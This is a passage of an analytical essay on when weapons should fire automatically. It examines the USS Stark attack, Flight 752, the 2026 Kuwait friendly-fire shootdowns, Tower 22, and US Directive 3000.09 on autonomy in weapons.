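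At 9:03 p.m., with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning. The tactical action officer told him to wait. The aircraft turned toward the ship at 9:05, and nobody in the center noticed. The Mirage fired its first missile at about 9:07, when the officer saw the turn and began calling people to their stations. A lookout saw the launch as a bright light on the horizon, but the first report described it as a surface contact. When the lookout recognized an incoming missile, the warning reached the bridge and a sailor on a telephone in the center, but not the tactical action officer. The first missile struck at about 9:09, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later.

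Brindel told reporters that he kept automatic fire off because the gun might otherwise shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The concern was reasonable, because Iraqi aircraft flew over US warships every day. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* counts 330 Iraqi missions against shipping in the previous nine months. US forces were also anxious not to shoot down a pilot from a country that was almost an ally.

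But this reason did not apply in the last two minutes. The Mirage was still about 10 nautical miles away when the first missile arrived, far beyond the gun's range. Turning on automatic fire when the aircraft turned toward the ship would not have endangered the pilot unless he came much closer. The gun could have fired only at objects about to reach the Stark, and the only ones that night were the two missiles.

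### Would automatic fire have saved the Stark?

The Naval Institute thinks the gun might have countered both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship's side toward the attacker. The turn mattered too because the missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's firing arc. The ship never turned to give the gun a clear shot.

The gun's condition is another reason for doubt. It had repeatedly failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the fault was still there when the ship left port that morning. The crew had last fired it on 22 March, and a required calibration firing was overdue, partly because they wrongly believed that they could only fire it for training in an approved gunnery area. Brindel had been assured that the gun would work in an emergency mode. Automatic fire would have given the Stark a chance that standby did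 not, but it's impossible to say how good.

The inquiry mostly blamed the ship's leaders. In unclassified passages quoted by the Naval Institute, it found that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that his team's readiness for air attack "had disintegrated". It considered the rules of engagement sufficient. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and the ship's weapons officer, and both were leaving the service.

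The Naval Institute also blames the peacetime attitude of US forces in the Gulf, where commanders worried more about political incidents than air attack. That helps explain the calm of the Stark's crew, but the Coontz, under the same command, had responded differently when a Mirage approached it three days earlier. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the plane, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship. The crew had prepared to fire while keeping the decision in their own hands, and the Stark's crew could have done the same.

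### USS Gravely, January 2024

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. The missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, or about six seconds from impact at the speed Tollast gives. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that it was the first time a US ship had used the gun since the Houthi attacks began. Destroyers had shot down earlier missiles at eight miles or more, about 45 seconds away.

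Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that an official confirmed the use of Phalanx but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it in time. It is also not public whether the gun was set to fire automatically. At that distance, it more likely fired automatically, though an operator who was already watching the missile could have fired it.

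The Gravely incident shows that the gun can work in combat as a last defense. It gives little evidence of how the gun would perform against several missiles at once, and van Tol noted that the Houthi weapons so far did not seem to be very advanced.

### When automatic fire is tolerable

If we count only lives, the rule from the one-minute case helps explain why a ship can accept automatic fire at very short range. If a missile would kill 37 sailors and firing by mistake would kill two people in an aircraft, F / L is 2 / 37, and firing is the better default when the chance of a real attack exceeds about 5%. If the aircraft could be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to about 89%. These figures assume that the gun always hits and that a missile it doesn't fire on always kills 37, but they show how much the threshold depends on which aircraft could come within the gun's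 range.

The Phalanx's short range keeps most other aircraft out of danger. An airliner on its normal route does not pass within a mile of a warship at low altitude, but a long-range missile under the same default could reach the airliner, as the Vincennes's missiles reached Flight 655 eight miles away. Friendly ships need a larger safe distance than the gun's effective range of 1,490 meters, because rounds that miss can travel 5,500 meters.

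If ships have to sail closer together than that, the gun needs a sector in which it may not fire. The Missouri was about 270 meters long, so at 4 kilometers it took up about 4 degrees of the Jarrett's horizon. Blocking 10 degrees around it would have left the gun free to fire across 97% of the horizon. However, the gun cannot fire at a missile arriving through the blocked sector, and the sector has to move as the ships do.

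A minimum target speed is useful because it limits automatic fire to targets that leave no time for an operator's consent. A missile at 1,100 kilometers an hour crosses the last nautical mile in six seconds, but a drone at 200 kilometers an hour takes 33, long enough for an attentive operator to assess a single target and decide. The minimum should also exclude drifting chaff if the radar measures its speed correctly. It would not have protected the A-6E in an exercise, because the jet flew at the same speed as the target it was towing. The ship's crew needed to keep the gun off until the jet was clear.

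The hardest limit to set is how long automatic fire stays on. Leaving it on for a whole deployment puts every helicopter and jet that comes close to the ship at risk, while leaving it off requires someone to notice an attack early enough to turn it on. The Stark's crew had about four minutes between the Mirage's turn and the first hit. That was enough time to take the gun off standby, but for about half of it nobody in the combat information center realized that the aircraft had turned. A ship that keeps automatic fire off therefore needs a fixed rule for when to turn it on, such as when an armed aircraft turns toward the ship within missile range, and an operator who stays at the gun's controls.

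## Tehran 2020 and Kuwait 2026: when people fire without an automatic mode

The crew of the Stark had permission to fire but did not. In Tehran on 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile operator fired twice at an airliner without permission, killing all 176 people on board. In Kuwait on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American fighters, and some commentators blamed an automated missile system before anyone had established which weapon had fired. In both cases, a person appears to have decided to fire.

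### Flight 752

The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier, and around 4 a.m. Iran raised the alert level of its air defenses, according to World of Aviation. Airliners kept flying, but the military told civilian controllers that each departure now needed military clearance, as AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, received its clearance at 6:10 and took off about two minutes later.

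The launcher was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles. It belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Binnie (2020). Iran's Civil Aviation Organization (CAO) issued a factual report in July 2020. The final report followed in March 2021, according to *Accident to the Boeing 737 registered UR-PSR operated by Air Ukraine International*, a page by the French accident investigation agency, BEA.

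By Iran's account, the unit moved 100 meters at 4:54 a.m., and a mistake in realigning its radar left a 107-degree error. DW quotes the CAO as saying that this error "initiated a hazard chain". The final report put the error at 105 degrees. The unit then stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner took off.

A radar with this fault shows each object at the right distance but in the wrong direction, and it turns every heading by the same angle. Flight 752 was flying northwest on a heading of 309 degrees, so the false heading was

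309 + 107 − 360 = 56 degrees,

which is northeast. An airliner leaving the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from the southwest. The operator took it for a threat, and Iran later said its forces had believed it was an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

The misalignment doesn't fully explain this mistake, because an error in direction leaves a track's speed and altitude unchanged. An airliner climbs after takeoff, while a cruise missile usually flies low toward its target. The CAO found that the operator could have identified the plane as an airliner despite the false trajectory, according to SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*.

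The procedures required the operator to get approval from a coordination center before firing, a safeguard that did not depend on the radar. In American terms this was close to weapons hold under centralized control, where an operator who gets no answer may not fire. The operator could not get a response from the center and fired anyway. The operator fired a second missile 30 seconds later because the track was continuing on its course, as either an attacking missile or an airliner would.

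### What Canada disputes

In *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the Canadian government's Forensic Team reviews the four errors that Iran reported: the misalignment, the defective communication, the misidentification and the launch without approval. The team calls them an incomplete explanation.

Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures* doubts the misalignment story most directly, calling it "unsubstantiated and questionable" because Iran never specified what the crew did during the move and the standby period. Experts told the team that if standby meant switching the radar off, the crew would have had less chance to notice the error. That would make Iran's account more believable, but Iran has not said whether the crew switched the radar off.

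The larger dispute is over who was responsible. Iran's final report concentrates on the operator, while the Forensic Team points to the command level directly above the launcher, which its military experts said was responsible for overseeing the operator. The team thought this command should have noticed such a large misalignment and told the operator to stand down, and that the shootdown would not have occurred if command and control had been working.

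A commander could have noticed by comparing radars. If a unit's radar is wrong by an angle θ, an aircraft at distance d appears in a place that is off by

2 × d × sin(θ / 2).

With a 105-degree misalignment, an aircraft 10 kilometers away appears about 16 kilometers from its true position. Any second radar covering the same sky would have shown the aircraft far from where the launcher's crew saw it. But someone had to compare the two, and by Iran's account the unit had come off standby only minutes earlier. Canada's criticism is therefore stronger about the roughly 78 minutes between the launcher's move and the aircraft's takeoff, when a commander could have required an alignment check, than about the last few minutes.

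Canada also has a good reason to look beyond the operator. Iran describes the four failures as an unanticipated chain of events. If each happened independently on one night in 50, all four would coincide on about one night in 6 million. A command that neither checked its launchers' alignment nor tested their communications would make several of these failures more likely at once. Four separate pieces of bad luck are therefore a weak explanation, though this doesn't prove that Iran's command was that careless.

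### A rule that one person could break

If Iran's account of the launch is right, following the rule would have saved the airliner, but nothing except the operator's obedience enforced it. Weapons hold has the same weakness, because an operator can still fire under any weapons control status unless the equipment prevents it.

One remedy is a lock that keeps the launcher from firing until the coordination center sends a code. A lock would have protected Flight 752 however badly the operator misread the display. But an enemy who jams the links or destroys the center would also keep every launcher that depends on them from firing.

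The rule from the one-minute case gives a rough threshold for firing without an answer. If a missile that gets through would kill 50 people and a mistaken launch would kill 176, firing is the better choice only when the chance of a real attack exceeds 176 / (176 + 50), or about 78%. If the missile would kill 500, the threshold drops to about 26%. One unexplained track will rarely raise the chance of an attack above 78% for a launcher near an international airport where airliners are taking off, but it often may for a launcher at the front, where there is no civilian traffic.

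A lock would also prevent firing in self-defense, which American doctrine allows even under weapons hold. An American-style hold might have permitted this launch if the operator believed the launcher was the target. The US rules for autonomous weapons that lose their communications link would not have prevented it either, because they restrict what the machine may do by itself, and here a person fired.

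Requiring a second person in the same vehicle to consent would add less protection than it seems to, because both people would be looking at the same misaligned picture. Sending the operator a list of departures might not have been enough either. The operator would have expected an airliner flying northwest, but the track on the display was heading northeast. An alert operator might have wondered why the airliner was missing, but the track would still have looked like something else.

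A better arrangement would make the center responsible for detecting a lost link. It could call each launcher at fixed intervals and stop departures whenever a launcher near the airport didn't answer. Airliners would wait on the ground for a few minutes, and the launcher could still fire. This might have saved Flight 752 if the link was already down at 6:10, because the military would have had a reason to withhold the clearance. If the link failed after takeoff, only a lock, a disciplined operator or an airspace closed to airliners would have helped. Closing the airspace was the surest of these, since it didn't depend on the operator or the communications.

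### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that three US Air Force F-15E Strike Eagles, two-seat strike fighters, had been "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington, or 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

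Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* points out that the statement did not specify whether the fire came from the ground or the air. A Patriot was an obvious possibility, because Kuwait has Patriot batteries and the system had shot down friendly aircraft in the same region in 2003. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible.

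By then a competing account had already appeared, which New Lines Magazine also mentioned. On 3 March the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, wrote that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three jets. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), an unnamed US official said one pilot had fired three missiles, and a second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

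Videos of the incident fit this account better than a Patriot shootdown. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes unconfirmed footage, which he thinks is genuine, that appears to show the F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage suggested a small missile fired from behind, probably a heat-seeking Sidewinder. The Aviationist adds that one F-15E was flying straight and level when it was hit and that the explosion looked small. A Sidewinder has a 9.4-kilogram warhead, about half the weight of the one on the F/A-18's more modern radar-guided missile.

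The straight flight suggests a heat-seeking missile, because a crew that knew a missile was coming would have tried to evade it. The F-15E can detect the radar signals that guide other missiles, but it has no sensor that warns of an approaching heat-seeking one. The straight flight also counts against Patriot, which tracks its targets by radar, although American crews over Kuwait may have been used to friendly Patriot radars and ignored them.

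If the press account is right, the pilot chose to fire each shot. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the aircraft's radar locks on to a target, points the Sidewinder at it and shows a cue to shoot, but the missile leaves only when the pilot presses the trigger. The former pilot thought one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three. However, if the pilot who fired was already convinced that the aircraft were Iranian, the three trigger presses were not independent checks.

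### Why the pilot may have fired

Nobody has publicly explained how a pilot close enough to see the F-15Es could have mistaken them for enemy aircraft. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and wrong codes or a fault could have prevented a friendly reply. The Aviationist argues that the lack of a reply alone should not have led to a launch, because Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye when other methods fail.

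Pilots can also misidentify aircraft by eye. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after a visual identification, killing 26 people. The former F/A-18 pilot suggested that a controller on the ground might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then "[saw] what he wanted to see", but considered even this barely plausible. If a controller did authorize the shots, a second person approved them, and the mistake may have begun with the controller's information about which aircraft were where.

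In an interview on Iranian state television on 17 June, Iranian pilots said they had bombed the US Army's Camp Buehring in Kuwait from F-5 fighters and that the raid had confused the Kuwaiti military into shooting down the American jets. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports the claim and also describes the Wall Street Journal's account as uncorroborated.

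The pilots could not have known what the Kuwaiti pilot was thinking, and they had a strong motive to claim credit. The timing also weakens their claim. They date their raid to 1 March, the second day of the war, but the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti time. A raid the day before could have made Kuwaiti forces nervous about low-flying jets, but it would not have caused confusion at the moment of the shootdown.

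CENTCOM's statement of 2 March remains the latest official finding on who fired, and it attributes the shootdown only to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defenses. As of 12 August, American and Kuwaiti authorities had still not explained how it happened, according to *Iranian F-5s Bombing U.S. Forces In Kuwait Should Be A Wake-Up Call* (Trevithick, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's statement and identifies neither a weapon nor a shooter. The press reports are compatible with the official finding, because a fighter defending Kuwait's airspace is part of its air defenses. The F/A-18 is the most likely explanation, but neither government has confirmed it.

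### What it takes to blame the automation

In Kuwait, commentators drew a lesson about automation before they knew which weapon had fired. Even proof that it was a Patriot would not have shown that its automation was at fault, because a Patriot battery can be in semi-automatic mode for aircraft, or an operator can mislabel a track by hand. To blame the automatic mode, investigators would have to know which weapon fired, which mode it was in for that kind of target, and whether anyone consented to the shot.

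This standard can be too strict if it stops people from learning anything until a military publishes its records. The mode of the battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 is still uncertain, yet the inquiry could show that its criteria for classifying a target as a missile were too broad. That finding matters in either mode, since a wrong label is dangerous whether a computer or a person acts on it. Only conclusions that depend on the mode, such as a call to ban automatic fire, have to wait for evidence about it.

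The same caution applies to blaming the person, because we can know who consented to fire without knowing why the target looked hostile. The F/A-18's computer points the missile and prompts the pilot to shoot, so faulty identification data could have contributed even though the pilot pressed the trigger. In Tehran, a misaligned radar gave the operator a false picture.

The investigation of a more recent case is at the same early stage. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks. Two days later, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CENTCOM identified the kind of shooter much sooner than it has for Kuwait, but it did not name the weapon, and it is unclear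 whether anything hit the F-16. Until the full investigation answers those questions, the loss is evidence that friendly fire continues among crewed aircraft, but not that automation caused it.

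## The US rules on autonomy in weapons

Officials decide to build an automatic mode, test it and put it into service long before a commander or crew chooses the weapons control status and engagement mode. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs those earlier decisions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the January 2023 revision was the first major update.

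The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the baseline for judging any update.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. It sets general requirements for all weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and requires a senior review for some of them. Many people have misread it, including people in the Pentagon. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks, a national security site, that many colleagues believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

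### What every weapon must have

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A captain who turns on a Phalanx gun's automatic fire for ten minutes during a missile attack has exercised judgment, but the directive leaves open whether that is enough. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

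Other requirements are more concrete. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

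The directive also requires the services to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would count, although those who fired on the Tornado believed it was a missile. The directive defines "minimize" as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and rules out reading it as a requirement to avoid all risk by never firing. The trade-off is the same as in the one-minute case, but the directive gives no figure for acceptable risk.

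### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon under control by veto is autonomous. A weapon under control by consent is semi-autonomous, a category for weapons that engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

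A specific group means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class of targets. An Aegis captain who activates a doctrine statement to fire at any fast, low track from the north has described a class, so the system acts as an autonomous weapon when it picks a track that fits. Tan raises a harder case, in which an operator selects a tank formation but the tanks scatter before the weapons arrive. It is unclear whether the scattered tanks are still the group the operator chose.

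The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many existing weapons fit more than one category depending on their mode. The directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior review.

The semi-autonomous category is broad: the software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage. Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 version approved all such weapons. The Tornado case supports the objection. A person probably decided to fire, but the decision rested mostly on the software's label, and a purely semi-autonomous weapon that worked this way would need no senior review.

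### The exemption for sudden or mass attack

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against time-critical attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers. The defense must be local, and the targets must be materiel, the military word for equipment.

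Applied to the systems in the earlier accidents, the rules seem to give these results:

| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, operator consents to each target | Semi-autonomous | Not required for this use |
| Patriot, automatic fire at ballistic missiles attacking an air base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
| Aegis, automatic fire at missiles attacking the ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
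| Phalanx, automatic fire at missiles attacking the ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
| Patriot, automatic fire at a lone aircraft that leaves time for consent | Operator-supervised autonomous | Apparently required |

The last row matters because the directive forbids combatant commanders from using an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander who let Patriot fire automatically at ordinary aircraft could therefore breach the directive. However, the directive does not define "time-critical", "saturation" or "local", so a commander could argue that firing at any fast aircraft near a base is exempt. It is also less clear whether Patriot is exempt when it protects a city or an advancing army, since neither is obviously an installation.

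The Pentagon had fielded all three systems long before 2012, so their original versions never went through this review, but modified versions might need it. The 2023 text covers "networked" defense by weapons located away from the base they protect, which seems to fit a Patriot battery connected to the Army's new command network.

The case for the exemption is that these weapons protect people who would otherwise die while an operator considered each target. Exempt weapons must still meet the general requirements for testing, displays and training, and pass a legal review. But the exemption treats sudden attacks and mass attacks alike, although a missile alarm is much more reliable in a mass attack. A false alarm about a single, sudden missile led to the loss of the F/A-18.

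The exemption also requires supervision, meaning that the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A Phalanx operator has a few seconds at most to do this, so the gun meets the condition mainly because the crew can switch off automatic fire beforehand.

It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticizes the directive as too weak, cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out notification requirements for such waivers.

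### When the weapon loses its link

An operator who controls a weapon by radio can lose contact with it through a fault or enemy jamming. If that happened, the 2012 directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already selected. They could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen.

The 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definitions and general requirements lead to a similar result. A weapon designed to pick new targets after losing its link does not count as semi-autonomous, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. All covered weapons must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, which it can't get without a link.

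Suppose an operator sends an armed drone to attack one radar within ten minutes, and jamming cuts the link after four minutes. The drone may continue to that radar. If it hasn't found the radar by the tenth minute, it must stop, even if it has detected another one nearby.

The change still weakens the rule, because officials can now approve, after a review, a design that the old text prohibited. The military has a reason to want that option. War on the Rocks notes that the war in Ukraine showed how electronic warfare can cut off remotely piloted weapons.

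The exemption for supervised defenses should be harder to use in this situation. The directive defines them as weapons whose operators can stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and it lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A remote gun that kept selecting targets after its operator lost all means of stopping it would not seem to meet that definition.

None of this covers a Patriot battery that loses contact with headquarters, because its operators can still control the launchers. The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated in this way. Air defense doctrine governs when such a battery may fire, and the directive does not require an isolated crew to be more cautious.

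### Would the directive have caught the accidents?

Patriot shot down the Tornado after classifying it as a missile under criteria that were too broad. The most relevant US provision requires senior reviewers to check, before a weapon is developed, that its target selection logic accounts for risks to non-targets. But Patriot would be largely exempt from the review that includes this check.

The general duty to test would still apply, but it might not have been enough. Testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody corrected the fault. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but does not specify what error rate should stop its release.

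Testing also has a statistical limit. If a system mislabels a fraction e of friendly flights, the chance of seeing no error in n independent test flights is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below e, testers need about

n = 3 / e

flights without an error. A system that mislabels 1 flight in 1,000 would probably reveal the fault within 3,000 flights. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 41,000, the stricter of the two limits calculated earlier, would take about 123,000 flights. That is three times the number coalition aircraft flew in the 30 days of the 2003 war that the Defense Science Board studied. Simulation can supply many of them, but only as reliably as it reproduces real flights.

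The duty to monitor whether a new operating environment calls for more testing would have had a better chance of catching the Tornado's problem. Before the war, it could have led someone to ask whether criteria based on missiles from around the world suited Iraq.

The display requirement closely fits the F/A-18 case, in which an order to ready the launchers caused automatic fire. A display that met the requirement would have warned that the system would fire as soon as the launchers became ready. The directive also requires testers to examine new operating states, but that duty mainly concerns changes to the system. Commanders had introduced the standby precaution during the war by changing only how they used the system.

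Testers could have looked for such combinations in advance. There are 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations of two engagement modes, two launcher settings, three weapons control statuses, and working or non-working IFF. That makes 24 × 23 = 552 possible changes from one combination to another. The fatal step in 2003 was one of these changes, so testing each combination separately could have missed it.

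The directive applies less clearly to the Vincennes, whose crew had no indicator showing whether the airliner was climbing or descending. It requires displays that let operators make informed decisions about targets, which should cover a missing indicator, but its specific examples concern what the system is doing, not how it shows the target's behavior. The problem might have shown up in a realistic test with a climbing airliner and a busy crew, but probably not in a scripted test with expected threats.

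The Gettysburg accident is the most direct test of the directive, because the 2023 text was in force when the cruiser shot down the Super Hornet. Aegis should have come under the directive's general requirements in either mode. The operators on duty did not know that their IFF was failing, which is hard to reconcile with "transparent feedback on system status". The requirement did not ensure that this crew had a working warning. However, much of the ship's equipment may have been designed before the 2023 text, and one accident can't show how well the directive works overall.

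### Hawley's "warm body" and the defenders' reply

Hawley doubted the value of such general requirements in 2017, before the 2023 revision. He wrote that Patriot and similar systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems, and officials could declare it met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

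Hawley objects to more than the wording. People are poor at watching a system for hours and then stepping in at the right second, and he thinks it is unreasonable in many respects to expect them to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. If he is right, the exemption for supervised defenses relies on human supervision that often fails.

Defenders of the directive reply that no single definition would suit every weapon, as the United States argued in 2016. A rule giving operators at least ten seconds to consider each target, for example, would ban automatic fire by Phalanx, but a rule loose enough for Phalanx would also let a system automatically launch a long-range missile at an airliner. Defenders also see the directive as a process for deciding which weapons need closer scrutiny. Lawfare, a national security law site, makes the same point in response to the belief that the directive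 is a ban. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 revision welcomed its clarifications, a flowchart, and a working group to guide officials through the review.

This answers the demand for one definition well, but not Hawley's complaint about evidence, because a service can certify its training and displays without showing that crews stop wrong engagements. For weapons under senior review, officials must verify before fielding that the displays, doctrine and training have been shown to allow human judgment. Extending that check to exempt systems would help, particularly if it included surprise tests. If crews stopped only two of ten wrong engagements in such tests, the Army would have a specific reason to restrict automatic mode.

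### The 2026 dispute over the rewrite

The White House's order for an update sets the competing goals of removing unnecessary barriers to AI in the military and making systems reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition describes control by veto, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode could meet it.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He was concerned that rapidly updating the directive could shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment, putting US troops and allies at risk. According to his office, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems.

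The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. A statute would be harder for a defense secretary to change than a directive, but the phrase would not by itself settle how much judgment is appropriate.

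### Drones and the base commander

Small drones are hard to handle under firing permissions designed for aircraft and large missiles. They are cheap, fly low, and may appear only when close to their target. A small outpost may have no Patriot battery or sector headquarters covering it, so the people there often have to stop the drone themselves.

The U.S. Air Force's 2025 advisory on defending air bases interprets existing doctrine but is not itself authoritative. Many airmen believed that the Army alone was responsible for the air defense of their bases, partly because of a 1984 agreement that has since expired. The advisory tells base commanders not to assume that other forces will be available. Commanders with delegated authority may use their own short-range weapons inside a base defense zone, an area no larger than those weapons can cover, with set procedures for entry, exit and identification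 of friend or foe. A base operations center directs the defense.

The small zone limits the harm from a mistake, as Phalanx's short range does. The entry and exit procedures also help the crew recognize friendly aircraft, but they work less well for friendly drones. In a later advisory, *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, the Air Force warns that small drones are hard to detect and identify because of their size, low flight and weak signals. It also quotes joint doctrine that smaller drones typically don't need to appear on the daily list of planned flights unless they could get in the way of other aircraft. A crew may therefore be unable to identify an unknown drone by checking that list. The advisory leaves open who has the airspace authority to prevent fratricide when crewed aircraft, drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to strike) come into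 conflict.

The directive lets a supervised gun that defends a base against sudden drone attacks skip senior review. Delegation may remove a second outside check by letting the base commander use the gun without asking a higher headquarters. Autonomous jammers that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt from the review, even without operator supervision. Local control is quicker, but it depends on the base getting its settings right.

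### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. Early press reports citing US officials differed on why nobody had stopped it. Some said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Others said it might have flown too low to detect.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the defenders mistook the drone for one of their own, the error was the reverse of the one in the Patriot cases, and better procedures for returning drones could have helped. If nobody detected the drone, the outpost needed better sensors, and changing the permission to fire would have made no difference.

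The rule from the one-minute case helps a base decide when to fire at a drone it can't identify. Suppose friendly drones return 140 times for every hostile drone that arrives, and the crew can't identify 5% of the friendly drones or any of the hostile ones. The crew will see seven unidentified friendly drones for each hostile one, so an unidentified drone has a 12.5% chance of being hostile. If losing a friendly drone is one-hundredth as bad as a hit on the base, firing is the better default whenever that chance exceeds about 1%.

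If the track could be a helicopter with five people on board, and three people are at risk on the ground, the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 3), or 62.5%. A default of firing at unidentified drones is therefore reasonable only where the crew can reliably tell them from crewed aircraft, which is hardest during a mixed attack. Drone attacks preceded the loss of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and, by press accounts, the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait.

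### The cost of saying no

On US soil, a base commander normally acts under standing rules for the use of force or under federal law, and may have to coordinate with civilian agencies. The Air Force's 2025 advisory warns that this coordination can delay a response if nobody arranges it in advance. It cites the submarine bases at Kings Bay, Georgia, and Bangor, Washington, where prohibited airspace helps guards recognize a possible threat.

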